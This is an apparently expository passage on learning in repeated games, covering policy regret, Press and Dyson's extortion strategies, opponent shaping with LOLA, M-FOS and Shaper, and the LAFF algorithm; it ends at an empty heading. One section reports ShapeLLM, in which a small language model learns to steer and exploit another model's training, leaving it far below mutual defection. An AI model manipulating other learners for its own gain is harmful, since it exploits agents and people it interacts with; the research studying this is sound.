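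max over a of Σᵢ uᵢ(a, …, a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ₋ₘ, …, aᵢ).

The first sum is what the learner would have earned if it had played a in every round and the environment had reacted to those choices. Against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, m is 1. Constant cooperation would earn 3 per round, and constant defection would earn 1 per round after the first. A learner that always defects therefore has a policy regret of 2 per round but no ordinary regret. A learner that always cooperates has ordinary regret but no policy regret.

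A memory of m rounds is a restrictive assumption in a repeated game. If Row defects once, Column may react, Row may react to that, and the effects can last much longer than either player's memory. A 2018 extension of policy regret to games compares the learner only with constant actions, and its guarantee requires opponents whose strategies hardly depend on recent moves.

Liu and colleagues designed Repeated Policy Regret to relax these limits. Let J(σ, τ) be the learner's expected total payoff if it uses strategy σ and its opponent uses τ, where both can respond to the history of play. If the learner used σ₀, its regret is

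max over σ in S of J(σ, τ) − J(σ₀, τ),

where S is the set of strategies allowed in the comparison. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have almost no regret by this measure. A player could gain 2 by defecting in the last round, but defecting earlier gains nothing more, because the other player would retaliate.

In Chicken, for example, suppose Column yields if Row insisted in the previous round and insists otherwise. If Row settles on yielding, it earns 0.25 per round and has no ordinary regret. If it had always insisted, it would have crashed once and then earned 1 per round. Its Repeated Policy Regret is therefore about 0.75 per round, which correctly shows that it should have insisted.

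### What the guarantee requires

No learner can keep Repeated Policy Regret low against every opponent. Liu and colleagues prove this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent has two extra actions for the first round. Its choice between them determines whether it copies the learner's first move in round 2 or does the opposite. It then repeats its round-2 move in every later round. The learner must choose its first move without knowing which rule applies, and an opponent that knows how likely the learner is to make each move can pick the rule that makes its own permanent defection at least as likely as permanent cooperation. The learner then averages at most 2.5 per round after the first, although the right first move would have secured at least 3.

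The guarantee must therefore exclude opponents with perfect memory. It must also restrict the strategies the learner is compared with. If these could change arbitrarily from round to round, one of them would guess every coin toss correctly, and no learner could match it. So Liu and colleagues assume that the comparison strategies change slowly and that events far in the past have little influence on either player.

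Under these assumptions they give three algorithms. One relies on a subroutine that solves hard optimisation problems, so it may not be practical. Another follows the gradient to reduce a simpler measure, which counts only the gain from changing strategy in one round at a time. The proof for this algorithm holds only if opponents react very weakly. With two players and two actions, an opponent's probability of cooperating can differ by at most 1/15 between any two histories, so the proof does not cover strategies like tit-for-tat.

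The remaining algorithm reduces Repeated Policy Regret itself and allows stronger reactions. It requires all players to remember a fixed number of rounds, sometimes choose at random, and change their strategies slowly. A tit-for-tat player that occasionally moves at random qualifies. The algorithm brings average regret below ε after on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where Δ is the total amount by which the opponents' strategies and the comparison strategy change. For a fixed Δ, halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds. The learner also needs to know the opponents' strategies from past rounds, including how they would have responded to histories that never occurred. Few learners have this information unless they can read the opponent's code.

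Liu and colleagues tested the gradient-based algorithm in Stag Hunt, where two hunters each earn 1 if both hunt a stag and 0.5 if both hunt a hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Over 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, with memories of one to three rounds, minimising the new measure could lead players to settle on the stag more often. This supports the claim that taking reactions into account can help learners coordinate. But both hunters earn the most when they hunt the stag together, so the experiment does not test whether a learner can resist an opponent that wants a larger share.

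If all players have low Repeated Policy Regret, their strategies are also close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, at least when players can deviate only by slowly changing strategies. In one equilibrium of repeated Chicken, Column always insists and Row always yields, so low Repeated Policy Regret does not rule out bullying either.

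## Extortion and the shaping of gradient learners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader gains nothing by committing to a fixed mix of actions, but it can gain a lot by reacting to the learner's moves, even if it remembers only one round. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player with one round of memory can force a fixed relation between its own average payoff and the other player's, whatever the other player does.

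### Zero-determinant strategies

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In Press and Dyson's example, a player whom we can call the extortioner cooperates with probability

- 11/13 if both players cooperated;
- 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated;
- 7/26 if only the other player cooperated;
- 0 if both defected.

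With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extortioner's average payoff X and the other player's average payoff Y then satisfy

X − 1 = 3(Y − 1).

The extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as the other player does. The number 3 is the extortion factor.

To see why this holds, we can score each of the extortioner's moves as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and compare it with the probability that the extortioner cooperates in the next round. After cooperating, the value drops from 1 to 11/13 or 1/2. After defecting, it rises from 0 to 7/26 or stays at 0. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because otherwise the extortioner's rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling forever.

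| Previous round | Change in the extortioner's probability of cooperating | (Extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it. The changes average zero, so the last column does too, which gives the relation between X and Y. The other player can influence how often each outcome occurs, but not this average. Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant because they derived the result by setting the determinant of a matrix to zero. They also proved that the other player cannot escape the relation by remembering more rounds or changing its strategy quickly.

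Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with an extortion factor of 1. Another strategy in the family fixes the other player's average payoff at any chosen level between 1 and 3, regardless of what that player does. A player using this strategy could reward any behaviour they liked by slowly raising or lowering the level.

### Why a payoff-climbing learner gives in

If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in a share v of the rounds, where v = (11/13)v + (7/26)(1 − v). This gives v = 7/11. The extortioner earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The other player earns 3 and 0 in the same rounds, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. No strategy earns more against the extortioner, so constant cooperation is a best response.

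A naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff and treats the opponent's current policy as fixed. Suppose it starts by always defecting, so both players earn 1. If it cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses 1 in that round. The extortioner then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each round in which it cooperates while the learner defects, it cooperates again with probability 1/2. The learner can therefore expect to defect against a cooperator in 7/13 of a round on average, and it earns 4 more in such a round than under mutual defection. Its expected gain is 28/13, or about 1.15 after subtracting the initial loss of 1. The learner therefore begins to cooperate more, and the extortioner gains three times as much from the change.

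The same is true of every later step. The learner cannot raise its own payoff without raising the extortioner's by three times as much.

The learner could still get stuck before reaching full cooperation. Press and Dyson did not prove that this never happens, but they tested it numerically. In ten runs with an extortion factor of 5, the learner always changed its strategy to raise its payoff, but some of its four probabilities were easier to change than others, with different weights in each run. All ten runs, and all of a much larger number of further trials, ended at the maximum of about 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the learner.

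A larger extortion factor gives the learner less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows, the extortioner's highest possible payoff approaches 13/3 (about 4.33), while the learner's approaches 1, which it could get by defecting.

A no-regret learner soon defects here, as it does in any repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than climbing this slope. Both players then earn about 1. Low regret therefore protects the learner from extortion but also prevents cooperation.

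A learner that expects the extortioner to react can also resist by defecting, which gives up part of its 1.91 in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this case to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, resisting only lowers the learner's payoff, just as refusing to swerve in Chicken only leads to a crash when the other driver's steering is jammed.

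### LOLA and the extra term

An extortioner plays one fixed strategy while its opponent learns. Opponent shaping is more active, because the agent chooses its behaviour to influence how the other agent's policy will change through learning. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), to avoid the mutual defection that two naive learners usually reach in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

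Let θ be a parameter of the agent's policy and φ a parameter of the opponent's. Their payoffs are V₁(θ, φ) and V₂(θ, φ). A naive learner with learning rate α changes θ by α · ∂V₁/∂θ. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own,

Δφ = β · ∂V₂/∂φ,

and improves the payoff it will get after that step, V₁(θ, φ + Δφ). Since Δφ depends on θ, the chain rule adds a second term:

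change in θ = α · [ ∂V₁/∂θ + β · (∂V₁/∂φ) · (∂²V₂/∂θ∂φ) ],

with both derivatives of V₁ taken at φ + Δφ. The factor ∂V₁/∂φ is the agent's benefit from a change in the opponent's policy. The factor ∂²V₂/∂θ∂φ measures how far the agent can alter the opponent's incentive to make that change.

For example, suppose the agent cooperates with probability θ after the opponent cooperates and otherwise defects, while the opponent cooperates with probability φ in every round. Both values start at 0.5. The naive gradient for θ is −0.75, so a naive learner would reciprocate less. But the opponent gains by cooperating more, and with β = 0.2 its next step raises φ to 0.6. At that point the first term of LOLA's update is −0.96 and the extra term is 0.2 × 2.9 × 3 = 1.74. LOLA therefore raises θ, because reciprocating more gives the opponent a stronger reason to cooperate.

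*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) compared LOLA with other learners. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.09, close to full cooperation. In the paper's version of Chicken, the extra term led LOLA to drive straight ahead with high probability after one update against most random policies. This earned it 0.94 out of a possible 1 against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, where a crash gives each player −100.

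Each LOLA agent treats the other as a naive learner, although neither is one. LOLA also requires the opponent's payoffs and learning rule, and it looks ahead only one of the opponent's learning steps.

### Shapers that learn across episodes

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, removes these requirements by treating the opponent's whole learning process as a game. Each move in this larger game is a complete episode of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

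1. M-FOS looks at the two policies from the last episode and chooses its policy for the next one.
2. The two agents play the episode.
3. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule.
4. After 100 episodes, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts M-FOS to raise its total payoff over all of them.

M-FOS can therefore accept a loss in early episodes if the opponent's later policy makes up for it. It learns from experience how the opponent's policy tends to change, so it does not need a formula for the opponent's learning rule. In these small games, however, it observes the opponent's current policy.

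Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified the design in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their agent, Shaper, is a single recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Shaper keeps this memory from episode to episode while the opponent learns, so it can react to both the last few moves and slower changes in the opponent's behaviour. The table gives the average payoffs against naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection yields −2.

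| Agent | Agent earns | Naive learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS (Lu and colleagues) | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS (Khan and colleagues) | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 |

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS by two methods and reported the better result for each opponent. With the other method, the naive learner earned −1.69, so the choice of training method matters. Khan and colleagues used a harder setting in which agents learned from sampled play instead of exact payoffs. Shaper did best and came close to the maximum of 0. When the opponent stopped learning after two episodes, Shaper switched to exploiting its frozen policy and averaged −0.8, while a version without memory across episodes averaged −1.25.

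Shaping can also help the opponent. In a grid world based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how they act when they meet. Shaper took most of the coins early on, especially the "defect" ones. The naive learner was left with mostly "cooperate" coins, earned some reward with them, and learned to collect more. Shaper ended up with 22.44 points per episode and the learner with 21.49, whereas two naive learners got 5.56 each. (Later training methods, such as COALA-PG and DUOS, aim for cooperation that also withstands exploiters.)

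### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) extended shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In each round, a prompt gave the model the payoffs and the previous moves, and the model answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D". An invalid answer brought a penalty, and the round did not count.

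The naive learner updated its weights by reinforcement learning after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated its weights only after each trial of five episodes, to raise its total reward over the trial. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred since the trial began, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". These counts let it detect changes in the opponent's behaviour from one episode to the next.

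In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In Chicken, two players who swerve get 2 each, a lone swerver gets 1 and the other player gets 3, and each player loses 5 in a crash. In Stag Hunt, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds.

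| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, the shaper acted like Bully. It sharply reduced its swerving early in training, and the opponent learned to swerve. Two naive learners also ended with one player swerving, but which one varied between runs. In Stag Hunt, the shaper led its opponent to the better equilibrium, while 90% of runs with two naive learners ended with both hunting hares.

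In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper began training by sharply cutting its own cooperation. It then held its cooperation steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. Opponents with different initial tendencies to cooperate all ended up with payoffs between 0.01 and 0.07. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper exploited its opponent less, earning 3.50 to the opponent's 0.53.

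The extra information in the shaper's prompt does not explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode, both learners still earned 1.00 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper also had a memory that spanned the opponent's updates and a reward that depended on those updates.

The experiments cover one small model, four simple games and a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with no conversation between the players. They do not show whether larger models that can reason and negotiate are as easy to steer. The risk exists only for models that keep training on data from their interactions.

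### How an opponent can fall below mutual defection

No fixed extortion strategy could have held the opponent to 0.10. Under such a strategy, the players' average payoffs are either both above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 or both below it. They cannot both be below 1, because the payoffs in each round of this game total at least 2. The opponent therefore averages at least 1, which limits the extortioner to about 3.67, less than the shaper earned.

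The opponent could also have secured 1 by always defecting. To average 0.10, it must have cooperated in nearly every round with a player that nearly always defected, so its play was far from a best response.

A gradient learner can be exploited because it changes its policy in small steps and so responds slowly when its opponent changes strategy. Lu and colleagues observed that M-FOS starts with tit-for-tat, which makes cooperation profitable for the learner. Once the learner cooperates often enough, M-FOS switches between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner keeps cooperating for a while after each switch to defection, and M-FOS restores the incentive to cooperate before the learner stops.

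To test this explanation, they replaced the naive learner with one that could see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand gradient steps towards the best response before playing. M-FOS then settled on something close to zero-determinant extortion and averaged −0.71. So the shaper can do no better than ordinary extortion against a learner that adapts quickly enough, but a slow learner can lose even more.

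This resembles the attack on mean-based learners in the three-action game, which also exploits outdated behaviour. But the opponents of M-FOS, Shaper and ShapeLLM averaged much less than their security values, which a no-regret learner cannot do for long. ShapeLLM's opponent had a regret of at least 0.9 per round, since always defecting would have earned it at least 1.

Too little exploration may also have contributed in ShapeLLM's case, because a model that almost always cooperates rarely finds out what defecting would earn. In a test with the actions listed in reverse order, both models initially cooperated about 99% of the time, and some runs stayed there until Garcia Segura and colleagues added a reward for exploring. They also measured the final payoffs with learning switched off, so 0.10 reflects the opponent's play at the end of training and does not show how long the opponent would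 have kept cooperating if training had continued.

### Extortioners against each other and against people

Extortion works only against a partner that gives in. If both players use Press and Dyson's example strategy, they eventually defect in the same round. Neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so each earns 1 per round from then on.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament with 204 strategies. Three extortionate strategies each won between 85% and 87% of their matches but ranked 200th to 202nd by average score, with about 1.82 per round. Most of their rounds ended in mutual defection. The top strategy won only 23% of its matches and scored 2.94 per round. Tit-for-tat won none of its matches and ranked 69th. The best strategies extorted weak opponents but cooperated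 with strong ones.

These programs were preset, but Press and Dyson's prediction concerns opponents that keep adjusting their play to earn more, as people might. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Some faced an extortioner, and others faced a "generous" zero-determinant strategy, which also forces a linear relation but never earns more than the other player. In all cases, the students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

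The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. The two extortionate programs outscored every student they played, but they averaged only €0.192 and €0.208 per round, compared with €0.235 and €0.237 for the generous programs. Against the stronger extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs did not cooperate at all.

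Hilbe and colleagues attribute this mainly to a wish for fairness, since the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment of this kind, and the results also cast doubt on the idea that people simply adapt towards higher payoffs.

But people punish less if they know that their opponent is a machine and have time to learn. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 256 students played against either the stronger extortioner or the stronger generous program from the earlier experiment. Some played 60 rounds and others 500, and only some knew that their opponent was a computer. Among those who knew and played 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. In the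 last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Among students who did not know, the generous program did better and 500 rounds increased its lead, so time to learn was not enough to make people give in.

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortion also emerges readily between people when one player has more strategic power than the other. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that bonuses for outscoring the other player help extortion persist.

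### Unbending strategies

The students who refused to cooperate made extortion less profitable. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies that do this systematically. They call a strategy "unbending" if raising the extortion factor against it always lowers the extortioner's payoff. The extortioner then earns the most by lowering the factor towards 1, which means an equal split.

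Generous zero-determinant strategies have this property. Consider a player that always cooperates after a round in which the other player cooperated. It cooperates with probability 1/8 after a round in which only it cooperated, and with probability 1/4 after mutual defection. By the same argument as for the extortioner, this strategy forces the relation

Y − 3 = 2(X − 3),

where Y is the generous player's average payoff and X the other player's. Whatever the other player loses compared with mutual cooperation, the generous player loses twice as much.

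If the other player is an extortioner with factor χ, it enforces X − 1 = χ(Y − 1) at the same time. Each relation is a straight line on a graph of the two payoffs, and the players' payoffs lie where the lines cross. The extortioner can change the slope of only its own line. As it raises χ, the crossing point moves down the generous player's line, away from the point where both earn 3, and both payoffs fall.

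| Extortion factor | Extortioner earns from a player that always cooperates | Extortioner earns from the generous player | Generous player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | About 3 | About 3 | About 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

A higher demand raises the extortioner's payoff against a player that always cooperates, but lowers it against the generous player, who responds to the extra defections by defecting more often.

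Some other successful strategies are also unbending. One, found by computer search, always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after a round in which it alone defected. It cooperates with probability 0.52 after being exploited and 0.12 after mutual defection. It came fourth in Knight and colleagues' tournament, so a strategy can resist extortion and still do well against a varied field. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that, in simulations of players who interact with their neighbours, the share using this strategy stays almost constant as extortioners become more demanding.

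The companion paper *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) does not restrict an adaptive opponent to extortion. It lets the opponent choose any probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperates and after the other player defects. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Generous strategies like the one above led every such learner to reciprocate cooperation fully. Strategies like the computer-designed one did not always succeed, because against some of them a learner that started with little cooperation could end up always defecting.

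This reverses the roles in Press and Dyson's analysis, where the extortioner stays fixed and the learner adapts. Here the extortioner adapts to a fixed, unbending player. If neither adapts, an extortioner with a factor of 3 earns 2.20 per round against the generous player, which earns 1.40. The generous player could have earned 1.91 by always cooperating, so holding out lowers its payoff by 0.51 and the extortioner's by 1.53. Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds, and found that the players could still reach fair cooperation, provided the unbending player stayed partly unbending.

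A fixed strategy also gives a shaper no learning process to manipulate. No opponent can average more than 3 against the generous player, because the forced relation would then put both players above 3, and the payoffs in a round never total more than 6. But against an opponent that always defects, the generous player still cooperates in two ninths of the rounds and averages only 0.78, less than its security value of 1.

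## An algorithm that adapts to fair opponents and punishes unfair ones

An algorithm can keep several strategies and learn during play which one suits the opponent. It then needs a way to tell when adapting would reward a bully.

### Algorithms that lead and follow

Manipulator (Powers and Shoham, 2005) is the algorithm described earlier that leads for a trial period. It is meant to do nearly as well as a best response against any opponent whose moves depend only on the last k rounds, reach an efficient equilibrium against a copy of itself, and never average much less than its security value. During the trial, it offers a bargain, as Godfather does, and observes the opponent's replies. If these replies fit a fixed rule with a short memory, Manipulator switches to the best response to that rule. Otherwise, it keeps leading if the bargain has yielded the expected payoff, and best-responds to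 the opponent's average play if it hasn't. If its average payoff drops below its security value, it plays its maximin strategy.

In Chicken, a Column that always insists follows the simplest possible fixed rule. Manipulator's first requirement therefore obliges it to yield.

Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, designed M-Qubed for players that do not know their opponent's payoffs. M-Qubed estimates the long-run value of each action after each recent history and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. All estimates start at the highest possible value, so it keeps trying actions until experience has shown that they disappoint. It also tracks its accumulated loss, which is how far its total payoff has fallen behind its security value. The probability that it plays safe is

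(accumulated loss / tolerated loss)¹⁰.

This probability is 0.1% at half the tolerated loss and 35% at nine tenths of it. Once the loss reaches the limit, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy for the rest of the game, so its long-run average payoff cannot stay below its security value. In one test it played rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, against an opponent that knew its current probability of playing each move. M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first, but its average payoff reached the security value of 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds.

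Neither safeguard helps against a bully in Chicken. M-Qubed's optimism makes it hold out for a while, but each crash lowers its estimate of the payoff from insisting, until yielding looks better. If its losses grow too large before then, it plays safe, which in Chicken also means yielding.

S++ is the best-known algorithm of this kind. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, gave it a set of "experts", complete strategies it can switch between. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the experts are four leaders and eight followers. Each leader aims at a particular pattern of play and punishes the opponent for deviating until the deviation is no longer profitable. With payoffs of 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection and 1 for a lone defector, a leader punishes one defection for two rounds.

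S++ decides which experts to consider by keeping an aspiration level. It starts at the highest payoff that any expert could reasonably hope for. After S++ has used an expert for τ rounds, the level becomes

0.99^τ × (old level) + (1 − 0.99^τ) × (average payoff over those τ rounds).

S++ considers only experts whose potential payoff is at least its current aspiration level. If Row in Chicken starts with an aspiration level of 0.75 and crashes in every round, the level falls to 0.25 after about 110 rounds, and yielding then becomes an option.

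Crandall's scoring method favours this outcome. It measures "disappointment", a version of policy regret that compares the algorithm with its best expert. Against a player that never backs down, the best expert is one that yields, so an algorithm must give in quickly to keep its disappointment low. Crandall reports that, by this measure, one algorithm did worse against Bully over the first 100 rounds with aspirations than without them, because its aspiration had to fall before it would try the accommodating experts. That delay would be an advantage for a learner meant to discourage bullies.

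An algorithm can avoid the problem by never following. If Row always plays its half of Littman and Stone's equilibrium, which punishes deviations from a fair outcome, no bully can profit. But Row then earns less than it could against some opponents. Against a Column that always yields in Chicken, a Row that uses a fair coin to choose between insisting and yielding earns 0.75 per round, when it could have earned 1 by always insisting.

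### Opponents and benchmarks

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari) introduces LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), an algorithm designed to combine the two approaches. LAFF follows an opponent only while doing so gives it a fair payoff. Both players know all the payoffs, can condition their moves on the last K rounds, and see a public random signal, which can serve as the coin in Chicken.

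LAFF is designed for three classes of opponent. A bounded-memory opponent applies a fixed rule to the last K rounds. A follower learns a best response once LAFF settles on a strategy, provided that response gives it what it considers fair. An adversarial opponent may choose its moves in any way, so LAFF cannot rely on any pattern in its play, though the opponent need not be hostile.

DiGiovanni and Tewari measure LAFF's regret against a different payoff for each of the three types of opponent, because no single benchmark suits them all. They split the followers into those that accept any enforceable bargain and those that accept nothing less than the egalitarian solution.

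| Opponent | Benchmark for LAFF | Benchmark in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Highest average payoff available against the opponent's rule | Depends on the rule |
| Follower that accepts any enforceable bargain | Enforceable bargain that pays LAFF the most | 1 |
| Follower that insists on a fair share | LAFF's egalitarian payoff | 0.625 |
| Adversarial | Security value | 0.25 |

### The four sub-algorithms

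LAFF has four strategies of its own.

The **egalitarian leader** plays its half of the egalitarian solution, using the public signal to coordinate. After a deviation, it holds the opponent to its security value for the shortest time that makes deviating a loss. As in the earlier examples, this punishment lasts two rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and zero in Chicken, where the leader follows the fair coin whatever Column does. When it takes over mid-game, it does not punish the opponent for moves made before it began signalling.

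The **bully leader** works the same way but aims for the enforceable bargain with the highest payoff for LAFF. In Chicken, it always insists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a memory of five rounds, it requires the opponent to cooperate in every round while LAFF defects in slightly more than half. This gives LAFF a payoff of about 4.07 and the opponent about 1.4.

The **conditional follower** starts as a Q-learning algorithm that learns the best response to the opponent's rule. At regular intervals it tests for exploitation by comparing its average payoff with the fair value V that its user has chosen. After τ rounds it concludes that the opponent is exploiting it if

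(average payoff) < V − R(τ)/τ,

where R(τ) is a bound on what Q-learning loses in τ rounds while it is still learning. Because R(τ) grows like τ^(2/3), the allowance R(τ)/τ shrinks like 1/τ^(1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many rounds. If the test fires, the follower stops learning and plays as the egalitarian leader instead, both now and whenever LAFF returns to it.

The **conditional maximin** strategy plays maximin while tracking the opponent's average payoff instead of its own. If that average exceeds roughly the opponent's egalitarian payoff, the strategy also switches to the egalitarian leader for the rest of the game.

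### The order of play

LAFF tries these strategies in a fixed order, from the most ambitious target to the least. It divides the game into epochs of H rounds. After each epoch, it computes its average payoff since the current strategy began. If this average is below the strategy's target by more than an allowance for chance and for the opponent's learning, LAFF moves to the next strategy and never returns to an earlier one. The exploitation tests run more often, every √H rounds, or every 100 rounds when an epoch has 10,000.

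The conditional follower appears three times in the sequence because LAFF cannot determine in advance how much the best response to a fixed rule will earn. That response may earn more than the bully bargain, less than the egalitarian payoff, or something in between.

Suppose that Column copies Row's last move in Chicken. The first follower learns to alternate and earns 0.625, short of its target of 1. LAFF then tries the bully leader, which refuses to yield. Column copies it, and the two crash until the next check. LAFF then switches to the second follower, whose target is 0.625, and stays with it as play returns to alternating. But LAFF does exploit opponents that learn to yield. If Column best-responds to Row's past play instead of copying the last move, it learns to yield to the bully leader, and LAFF earns 1 per round.

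The table shows what happens if Column insists in every round and V is 0.625.

| Strategy | Target | Row's play | Row earns | Column earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional follower | 1 | Learns to yield, then follows the coin | 0.25, then 0.125 | 1, then 0.5 |
| Bully leader | 1 | Insists | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional follower | 0.625 | Follows the coin | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Egalitarian leader | 0.625 | Follows the coin | 0.125 | 0.5 |
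| Conditional follower | 0.25 | Follows the coin | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Conditional maximin | None | Yields, then follows the coin | 0.25, then 0.125 | 1, then 0.5 |

Apart from two short periods of yielding, Column never gets what it wanted.

### Deterrence in Chicken

Against a Row that follows the coin, a Column that always insists averages only 0.5. It would average 0.625 by following the coin too, which is the most any strategy can earn against this Row. A Column that knows this in advance has no reason to insist. If it finds out during the game, it can start following the coin in any round and average 0.625 from then on, because Row doesn't punish it for having insisted in earlier rounds.

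Row pays for this by averaging 0.125 instead of 0.25 while Column keeps insisting. Whether the price is worth paying depends on how many opponents back down. Suppose that a share p of would-be bullies switch to the coin when they face LAFF, while the rest insist regardless. LAFF then expects

0.625p + 0.125(1 − p) = 0.125 + 0.5p

against them, compared with 0.25 for a learner that always gives in. LAFF does better if more than a quarter of them back down.

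Row must also detect an unfair opponent early enough. If Column gets 1 per round until Row notices and 0.5 afterwards, Column still benefits from insisting if Row takes more than a quarter of the game to notice. In a game of 200,000 rounds, Row has at most 50,000 rounds to learn to yield, decide that the payoff is unfair and change course.

Punishing an opponent sacrifices much less payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against constant defection, the egalitarian leader cooperates for two rounds and then defects for as long as the opponent does. While both defect, the leader earns 1 per round, the same as a best response would. A non-exploitable learner therefore faces the hardest tradeoff in games like Chicken, where it can deny the bully its gain only by accepting a worse outcome than the bully offers.

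### What the theorem guarantees

DiGiovanni and Tewari proved two things about LAFF. With high probability, its total regret over T rounds against every opponent in its target classes grows no faster than

(S·A·log(T²/δ))^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

up to a constant factor. S is the number of different histories a player can remember, A is the number of actions, and 5δ is the permitted probability of failure. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The other result is that LAFF meets their formal definition of non-exploitability if the game has an enforceable egalitarian solution. A bully's regret therefore grows in proportion to T.

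The proof of low regret depends on the order of the targets. If LAFF settles on a strategy whose target is higher than the benchmark for its actual opponent, it must be earning nearly that much, so it has little or no regret. Otherwise it keeps moving down the list until it reaches the strategy designed for this opponent. That strategy earns close to the benchmark, which is at least as high as the target, so the switching test almost never triggers another switch. The exploitation test must also avoid mistaking fair opponents for unfair ones. DiGiovanni and Tewari show that such mistakes are rare because the test allows for everything that Q-learning could plausibly lose while learning.

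For a bully the argument is about timing. The exploitation test almost always fires within the first half of an epoch, which leaves the egalitarian leader in charge for a fixed share of the game. Against that leader, the opponent's total over τ rounds is at most about

τE + 3√(½ τ log(T/δ)).

The second term becomes negligible in a long game. Over 200,000 rounds of Chicken with δ = 0.01, it allows Column at most about 0.02 above 0.625 per round. The bully leader poses no risk either, because a bargain that gives LAFF at least its egalitarian payoff cannot give the opponent more than the opponent's egalitarian payoff.

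### What the theorem assumes

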